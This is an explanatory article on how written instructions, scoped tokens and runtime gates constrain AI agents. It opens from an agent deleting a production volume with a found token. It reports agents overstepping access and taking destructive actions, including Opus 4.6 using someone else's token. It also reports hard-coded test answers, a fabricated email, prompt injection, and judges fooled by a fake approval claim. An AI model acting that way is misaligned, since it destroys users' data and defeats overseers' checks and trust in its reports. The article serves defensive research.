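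A thoughtful employee would have extended the rule to databases without being told. The agent extended it the same way in its explanation, where it called the deletion far worse than a forced push. But if PocketOS had enforced the rule with a formal guard that blocked those git commands, the database would still have been deleted, because the guard would have let the curl request through.

The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which does apply to the deletion. This rule is hard to enforce because records of the system's state do not show whether a model is guessing. A designer would have to replace it with a rule a program can check, such as requiring the agent to look up a volume's environment before deleting the volume.

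Even a rule against deleting production volumes might have failed. The agent was working on staging, but the volume belonged to production. If the model treated it as a staging volume, as its explanation suggests, it could have applied the rule and still deleted the volume. A written rule depends on the model identifying the situation correctly. A check on Railway's servers could instead use Railway's record of which environment a volume belongs to.

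### What an instruction does inside a model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each point, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

The scores depend on all the text the model has received, so an instruction can raise or lower any of them. But e^*z* is positive for every finite *z*, so no token's probability falls to zero. A command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it also stays above zero.

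Suppose a model is about to either ask the user for help or delete a volume, and the probability of deletion is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An instruction lowers the score for deletion by 5 relative to asking. This multiplies the odds by e⁻⁵, about 0.0067, so the probability of deletion falls to about 0.17%, or one in 600. Nobody sets the size of the reduction, which depends on the model's training and the rest of the text, so the same instruction may have a large effect in one conversation and hardly any in another.

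Many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, but this removes tokens for being unlikely, not for being forbidden by the instruction. If an obstacle makes a forbidden command likely, the system may keep it and discard safer alternatives. A program can also set a token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. This restricts the model's actions instead of instructing it, but it works poorly for a broad category like "destructive commands", because a model can write the same deletion in many ways.

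### A thousand steps in a row

If an agent follows a rule with probability *p* at each of *n* independent steps, it follows the rule at every step with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Compliance per step | All of 100 steps | All of 1,000 steps | All of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If an agent obeys a rule on 99.9% of steps, it will break the rule at least once in 63% of 1,000-step runs, and a single violation can do lasting damage if the forbidden action is irreversible. To keep 99% of such runs free of violations, the agent could break the rule only about once in 100,000 steps.

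Real steps are not independent. Most of them, such as reading a file, offer no opportunity to delete a database, so the danger is concentrated in a few situations, such as a failed login. Suppose each run has 1,000 steps, one run in ten contains such an obstacle, and the agent breaks the rule in 1% of steps in those runs and never in the others. Average compliance is still 99.9% per step, but 90% of runs are free of violations, compared with 37% if steps were independent. Nearly all the remaining runs contain at least one violation, and the average among them is ten. A developer whose tests never include such an obstacle would measure perfect compliance.

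Earlier steps also influence later ones, because the model reads its own previous output. It may follow prohibitions less reliably as the conversation grows longer, and it may be more likely to use a workaround if an earlier one went unchallenged. Finally, copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a situation that leads one customer's agent to break a rule may lead many other customers' agents to do the same.

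### How often models follow written rules

In February 2026, Anthropic described similar behaviour by the same model in its system card, a public report on how a model performed in tests before release. Staff had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to submit a code change to GitHub, but it wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system and used a misplaced access token that it had identified as someone else's. In another case, it used a setting with "DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED" in its name.

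Anthropic also tested how much an instruction reduces cheating. It gave models programming tasks designed to be impossible, so they could only give up or cheat, for example by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. In one version, Anthropic asked the model to report an unreasonable task and not to hard-code the answers.

| Model | Cheated with minimal instructions | Cheated when told not to |
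|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |

Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor across more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios graded by another Claude model. It was more cautious about risky actions, including deleting data volumes, and extra instructions noticeably improved its safety score. But when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, it often worked around impossible tasks even when its instructions discouraged this. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it.

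Developers can also train a model to be more careful, which changes its general behaviour and not just its instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits to the same files, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. For GPT-5.6, it relied on such training instead of extra warnings in the instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the largest version, Sol, scored 0.83 out of 1 for not overwriting a user's data, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both models scored 0.44 when the score counted only runs that also completed the task correctly. The test deliberately creates situations where the model could overwrite such data, so these scores do not measure how often it does so in everyday work.

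Sol did better at following a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. It scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for important messages and 0.93 for other cases.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* measured the effect of a single written rule. In its main test, an agent manages a purchasing project. The user requests steps out of order, cancels some and mentions others again after the agent has finished them. The agent must carry out each step once, and only when its prerequisites are met. The table shows how many projects Qwen3-235B handled correctly when it did not reason before each reply.

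| What the agent received | Projects handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Project plan, without the rule that each step happens only once | 27% |
| Plan with the rule | 38% |
| Plan with the rule and an accurate checklist | 55% |
| Plan with the rule and a specific directive at each turn | 84% |
| The same directives, with wrong steps blocked | 98% |

In one run, the agent acknowledged that a step was marked as done on the checklist, then repeated it. Reasoning before each reply narrowed the differences, and blocking no longer had a significant advantage over directives.

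An instruction's effect therefore varies greatly. One roughly halved cheating by Opus 4.6, but the written rule that Zhao and colleagues tested in ScienceWorld left the violation rate at 70%. The evidence on whether newer models are more reliable is mixed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on a later Anthropic system card, lists destructive behaviour in 40–48% of certain coding tests for Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for its successor Mythos Preview. The testers had written part of the conversation in advance, so these rates do not describe ordinary use either. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take or attempt actions the user had not asked for, although it still did so rarely.

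### The case for instructions

The rule against guessing applied to a deletion that nobody at PocketOS had foreseen. A formal rule covers only the actions and facts in its model, whereas "don't guess" can apply to databases, emails and payments without defining any of them. Whoever writes such an instruction also doesn't have to work out how the environment may respond, as the designer of a shield must.

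Instructions can also convey a purpose. A robot that knows someone is asleep in room B has a reason not to beep in the doorway, although no formal rule covers beeping. In Anthropic's coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 often noticed when a user's exact commands conflicted with what the user needed, and warned when those commands would destroy data. A program that checks only whether a command is permitted would have allowed any permitted command, even a harmful one.

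Limits stated as instructions are also easy to change. OpenAI puts its confirmation policy in text partly so that it can update the policy quickly when a problem appears and developers can adapt it to their own products. Railway publishes guides for agents on what an environment is and what to check before a change. Reading such a guide might have corrected the agent's mistake about staging.

Enforcement can make an agent perform worse when the rule depends on judgement. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* also includes a test in which the agent must recognise from ordinary text when to act. Giving the agent an accurate record worked at least as well as enforcement. When a program enforced its own interpretation of the text, which was sometimes wrong, a smaller model did worse than with the conversation alone.

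### What would have stopped this deletion

PocketOS had given its agent a task in the staging environment, but the agent could read files and run commands, so its action space included every action allowed by any token it found. Crane argues that vendors should put limits in the token system and in the programs that carry out deletions, because instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

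| Restriction | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited to one environment | Only if that environment was staging | A separate token for each environment |
| Token limited to domain commands | Yes | Railway has to define permissions for each command |
| Approval by a person through a separate channel | Yes, if the person noticed the mistake | Automatic scripts have to wait |
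| 48-hour delay | No, but PocketOS could have undone it | Unwanted volumes remain for two days |

The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes might not have prevented the deletion. Account, workspace and project tokens limit which parts of a customer's system can be reached, but not which commands can be run there. If Crane needed the token to manage the domains of his live service, even the narrowest of these would have had to cover production, so it could also have deleted the production volume. A token that permitted only domain commands would have stopped the agent, whatever it guessed about the environment.

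That restriction holds only if Railway checks every request correctly and the agent doesn't find a more powerful token in another file. Someone also has to predict which commands each job needs. If the prediction is too narrow, legitimate work stops until a person grants another permission, and people who tire of this tend to grant too much. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but PocketOS ended up with the broadest one because, as Abdelwahab admits, the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear.

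Crane would prefer that users confirm by typing the volume's name, but an agent can type a name as easily as a person can. Approval by text message or email works only if the agent has no access to the messages. This approval step would also interrupt automated scripts that rely on Railway to carry out commands immediately.

The delay Railway chose doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do, and it also protects against human mistakes. It would not have kept the rental firms' system running, but Crane could have restored the volume without waiting for Railway to recover the data. The delay has caused minor problems. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot told a customer that not even staff could shorten the wait. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon saw a volume still listed after deleting it, assumed the command had failed and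 kept repeating it.

Railway also offers agents a dedicated connection with a fixed list of tools, short-lived tokens and access only to the projects the user selects. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The claim can hold only for actions that pass through the connection. An agent that can also read files and run curl could still find an old token and send its request directly, as the PocketOS agent did. Railway has since made recovery easier with a command, introduced in its *Changelog #0306* (2026), that restores a database to an earlier moment as a separate service and leaves the original unchanged.

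## Checking an AI agent's tool calls before they run

An AI agent acts on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "transfer $300 to Bob". A gate allows or blocks each call before it runs. Like a shield, it works the same way regardless of how the agent makes its choices. PocketOS had no gate between its agent and its database.

### Three rules for an assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, develops a theory of gates around an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user. The assistant has three rules:

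1. Never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a fixed amount to the same recipient in one day.
3. Send nothing more once the user has revoked access.

Suppose the daily limit is $500 and only the user's accountant is on the approved list.

| Proposed call or event | What the gate checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer $300 to Bob | Bob has received $0 today | Allow |
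| Transfer $250 to Bob | Bob has received $300 today | Block |
| Transfer $200 to Bob | Bob has received $300 today | Allow |
| Email a passport number to the accountant | The accountant is on the list | Allow |
| Email a passport number to a landlord | The landlord is not on the list, and the text contains personal data | Block |
| The user revokes access | | The gate records this |
| Email "Thank you" to the accountant | The user has revoked access | Block |

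The gate counts only transfers that ran, so Bob's total is still $300 after the second call, and the third brings it exactly to the limit. For the second rule, the gate needs a counter for each recipient and day. The date has to come from a clock the agent can't change, or the agent could claim a new day had begun. The rule lets the assistant send $500 to each of a hundred people, since it limits each recipient separately.

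The first rule is harder to check. No record shows whether an email contains personal data, so a person or a program has to read the text.

### What a gate can enforce

In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor which can only watch a program and stop it enforces nothing but safety properties. Ray extends this result to gates, which have to decide before an action that nobody can undo. Ray sets two requirements:

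- The gate is sound if the actions that run never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
- The gate is transparent if it lets every call through unchanged whenever the agent's proposals comply with the rule.

Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise when the next action would break it. Ray assumes that at least one sequence of actions complies with the rule, and that the gate receives correct answers to any questions the rule depends on, such as whether a text contains personal data.

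To enforce such a rule, the gate tracks which actions have run and blocks a call only if it would complete a violation. It can wait until then because a blocked call has no effect outside the system, so blocking never breaks the rule. The shield for the water tank had to act earlier because the water could keep rising on its own.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property, and no gate can enforce it. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was going to confirm the payment next, so it isn't transparent. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the gate can't take the money back. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the confirmation could always still come. Every rule that isn't a safety property has the same problem. It forbids some endless sequence of calls whose every finite beginning could still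 continue into a permitted sequence, so a transparent gate has to let each call through. Ray proves that deciding at random or replacing calls with different ones doesn't help the gate here.

An older kind of monitor, the edit automaton, can enforce the payment rule by holding each payment until the agent confirms it. This works only if the payment can wait. Otherwise the designer can use a weaker rule, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A gate can enforce this rule, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed.

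A one-hour deadline would also turn the original rule into a safety property, but a gate could not enforce the deadline. The gate can neither make the agent confirm a payment nor stop time from passing, which is an uncontrollable event in Ramadge and Wonham's terms. Ray's theorem covers only events that the gate can block.

Designers may also want to check a set of rules before using it, for instance to find out whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. An algorithm exists for a more limited language, in which counters only go up and rules never compare one counter with another. That language is enough to express the daily limit and revoked access.

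### Four ways to write the rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. The daily limit could look like this:

```
rule @daily_limit
trigger transfer
check over_daily_limit
enforce stop
end
```

Here `over_daily_limit` is a predicate, a function that returns true or false, which the developer writes in Python. AgentSpec calls it just before each transfer and ends the agent's run if it returns true. A rule can instead prompt the user, carry out a prepared action or have a language model reconsider. The last option gives no guarantee, because it returns the decision to a model.

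Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec with rules they had written from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests. In one test, they gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts. Two categories, which accounted for 58 attempts, contained programs without the flaw the rules were written to detect. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one warning in six was unnecessary. In a driving simulator, the rules kept a car within the law in all eight scenarios. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds.

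Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. They designed the system against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email:

1. At first, the agent may only search for Alice's email.
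2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. A language model proposes permission to read emails and post to Slack. This adds permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds out that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
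4. One of the emails contains the hidden instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. Even if the model falls for this and proposes permission to send emails, the change needs approval.

A new list of permissions *P*′ takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *P* is the current list and *A*(*P*) is the set of calls it allows. This means the agent's action space cannot grow without approval. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, checks the condition. Progent blocks any call that no rule mentions. Its rules cover the tool and arguments of a single call, so the model would have to lower the permitted amount after each transfer to enforce a running total like the assistant's daily limit.

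*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) in which one language model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a second model reads untrusted material but has no access to tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every tool call. If an attacker's email changes a recipient's address, the interpreter can refuse to send private data there.

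For the assistant, this could replace the question of whether a text contains personal data with the easier question of whether any of it came from the user's private files. The interpreter records where the text came from, so nobody has to judge its meaning. The answers to the two questions can differ, since a private file may also contain information that isn't personal, such as a restaurant's address.

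*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, while agents completed tasks about as well as before. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and that some features of this language make a plan hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information can flow.

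Agent-C enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop's agent that may look up an order only after it has identified the customer. The formal rule requires that an earlier call successfully identified the customer and that the order belongs to that customer. While the model is still writing a call, Agent-C uses a solver to check whether the call would break a rule. If so, it goes back and makes the model write something else. Providers of closed models don't reveal the probability of every possible token, so with those models Agent-C rejects the whole call and requests another.

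In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, even though its instructions included the rule against it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

| System | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Dangerous household tasks carried out, by type of hazard | 0–78.57% | 0% |
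| AgentSpec | Safe household tasks completed | 58.62% | 54.26% |
| Progent | Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | Successful attacks in ASB, a similar test | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Agent-C | Compliance with the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% |
| Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Agent-C | Compliance with the rules, GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% |
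| Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, GPT-5 | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Progent's results don't test its guarantee, because Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every new permission. The low attack rates therefore depend on how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the permissions. The initial permissions alone, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced the attack success rate in AgentDojo to 2.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent to loosen its rules. The approval step prevents this only if the person or program giving approval recognises the attack. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

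Agent-C complied perfectly, as its design should ensure. Its gain in completed tasks is more informative, but Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. Some of the gain may therefore come from tasks that the unrestricted agent finished by breaking a rule.

### When a model has to judge

If a language model decides whether an email contains personal data, the guarantee for the assistant's first rule depends on that model's accuracy. Ray calls such a model a judge. It gives each call a score, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls. For any given miss rate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of statistics, gives the lowest rate of false blocks that any gate can achieve with the same information. Small miss rates can also add up over many attempts, as they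 do with written instructions.

A designer can use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target, as long as future violations resemble the examples. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a target of 5%, the method blocked every instruction with every judge.

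The result at 5% follows from the small sample. Each trial used about half of the 35 attackers' goals, 17 or 18, to set the threshold. With that few goals, the lowest miss rate the method can certify is about 5.3% to 5.6%, so even a judge that recognised every goal would have failed at 5%.

Attackers can also influence the judge directly. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already given approval to the text the judges read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. A threshold set on ordinary examples doesn't account for such attacks.

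In another experiment, Ray placed judges of two sizes between an agent and its tools and ran each arrangement 949 times.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

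Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge, and 5 only with it. Ray proves that records of an agent running without a gate are generally not enough to work out the best trade-off between safety and interference, because two agents may behave identically until the first block and differently afterwards.

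### What agents do after a block

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agents must follow written rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. The researchers tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the model made its calls directly. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and as a "verifier" that checked each call under a separate prompt. In the third, the verifier's prompt also included the rules.

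When the verifier rejected a call, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal ran anyway. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, but it means that even a verifier with perfect judgement would not have been guaranteed to block every bad call.

A completed task counts as safe only if the agent broke no rule along the way. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks completed, then the share completed safely.

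| Model and setting | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%; 0.0% | 25.3%; 0.7% | 23.3%; 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2%; 0.0% | 20.0%; 0.0% | 21.5%; 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%; 0.7% | 26.0%; 5.3% | 25.3%; 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9%; 2.6% | 5.5%; 4.4% | 5.5%; 2.9% |

Agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in all but one case. The verifier did not cause these low rates, because agents without one safely completed at most 2.6% of tasks, and adding one never lowered the rate. The "tax" in the title was mainly extra computation, as agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

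Many violations involved invented information. One customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search succeeded, and the agent completed the task without identifying the customer. Sah and colleagues recommend a gate that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session. A program can check this from records, as CaMeL does to check where data came from.

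The abstract reports that agents recovered from a block in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. In one airline task, the verifier stopped a flight change, and the agent then asked for identification and finished the task safely. Even when nothing went wrong, the agents completed only 21.3% of tasks, compared with 18.7% when the verifier rejected a call but no tool returned an error. Much of the low recovery rate therefore seems to reflect the agents' general weakness at these tasks.

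The paper is inconsistent about how much the verifier caught. The abstract gives up to 94% of forbidden actions, while the introduction gives 94% of episodes, or whole runs. The results section supports the abstract's figure, with 94.1% of forbidden proposals caught for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. But an audit found invented identifiers or similar errors in 93.7% of that model's shop episodes, counting all three arrangements, and it is hard to see how both figures can be right.

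### Gates that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used short programs instead of a prompted verifier to check tool calls. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed call, so an agent can cancel a booking against the airline's rules without getting an error. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

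Before each change, four gates compared the proposed call with the booking records. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Fifteen new runs of each task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five original runs on 26.0% of tasks with the gates, compared with 8.0% without them.

Success rose because the gates block forbidden cancellations, which leave the database in the wrong state and fail the task. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules don't allow. The gate checks the booking instead of relying on the customer, and agents with the gates solved the task in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 for agents without them.

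Reddy and colleagues then checked each blocked call against the correct solution.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The booking does not qualify for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent has not read the record it wants to change | 90 | 70 |
| The baggage change breaks the rules | 42 | 2 |
| The call changes the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Nearly all the gain came from the first gate. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, which shows that a program that always gives the same answer can be consistently wrong. If a gate crashed, the system let the call through. This avoided some false blocks, but the guarantee therefore also depends on the gate running without errors.

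Blocking a call did not always lead to success. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five runs. In the shop, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, the gates did not improve results, and an error in one gate blocked calls that the tools would have accepted. With GPT-5.2, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat this test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

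The two studies differ in their models, rules and measures of success, so they don't show that a program would have done better than Sah and colleagues' verifier on the same tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tested their gates on the tasks they had in mind when writing them. Each block came with an explanation, and they didn't test whether putting that information in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. Still, the cancellation gate's results suggest that enforcement can improve an agent's work when a program can read everything it needs from the records.

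### Turning English into rules

All these systems need someone to turn a requirement into a formal rule, and even the assistant's three short rules are ambiguous. "Send nothing more" may or may not include money, and "one day" depends on the time zone. A gate reliably applies the designer's interpretation, even if the user would disagree with it.

Language models can do the translation, but they make mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research on safe agents, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. It notes that incorrect translations are often valid in form, so a planner or validator may accept them. These figures don't apply directly to rules for a gate, because a PDDL file describes a whole planning problem, which is usually harder to write than a single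 rule.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for AgentSpec. The rules caught 87.26% of risky programs outside the examples that the model had seen, and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some of the mistakes were:

- Given a vague warning about pouring liquids, the model banned pouring altogether, including watering a plant.
- A rule to protect configuration files covered only files that the examples had named.
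- A speed limit for bad weather applied only in the fast lane.

The first mistake makes the agent less useful, while the other two leave gaps in its protection. A user would probably soon notice the ban on pouring, but might not discover a gap until something went wrong.

Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic and report that leading models can translate English into Agent-C's rules. Agent-C's refund rule is short enough for a person to check, while a full planning domain is harder to check.

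### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies in their review. They used GRADE to rate how certain the evidence was for the field's nine principal claims. Seven received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as low in 6 studies, moderate in 14, including *AgentSpec* and *The Verifier Tax*, and high in 12. The other 6 made no empirical claim that the reviewers could rate.

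According to the review, checking actions as they happen is the most mature approach, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. No system gave a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

The review has its own weaknesses. One person screened the results of the original ten-day search, and the team did not keep individual records of the studies they excluded after reading the full text. Three authors later screened a repeated search independently and largely agreed. The review also attributes the low rate of safe completions in *The Verifier Tax* to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. That may have happened in some runs, but agents without a verifier also had almost no safe completions.
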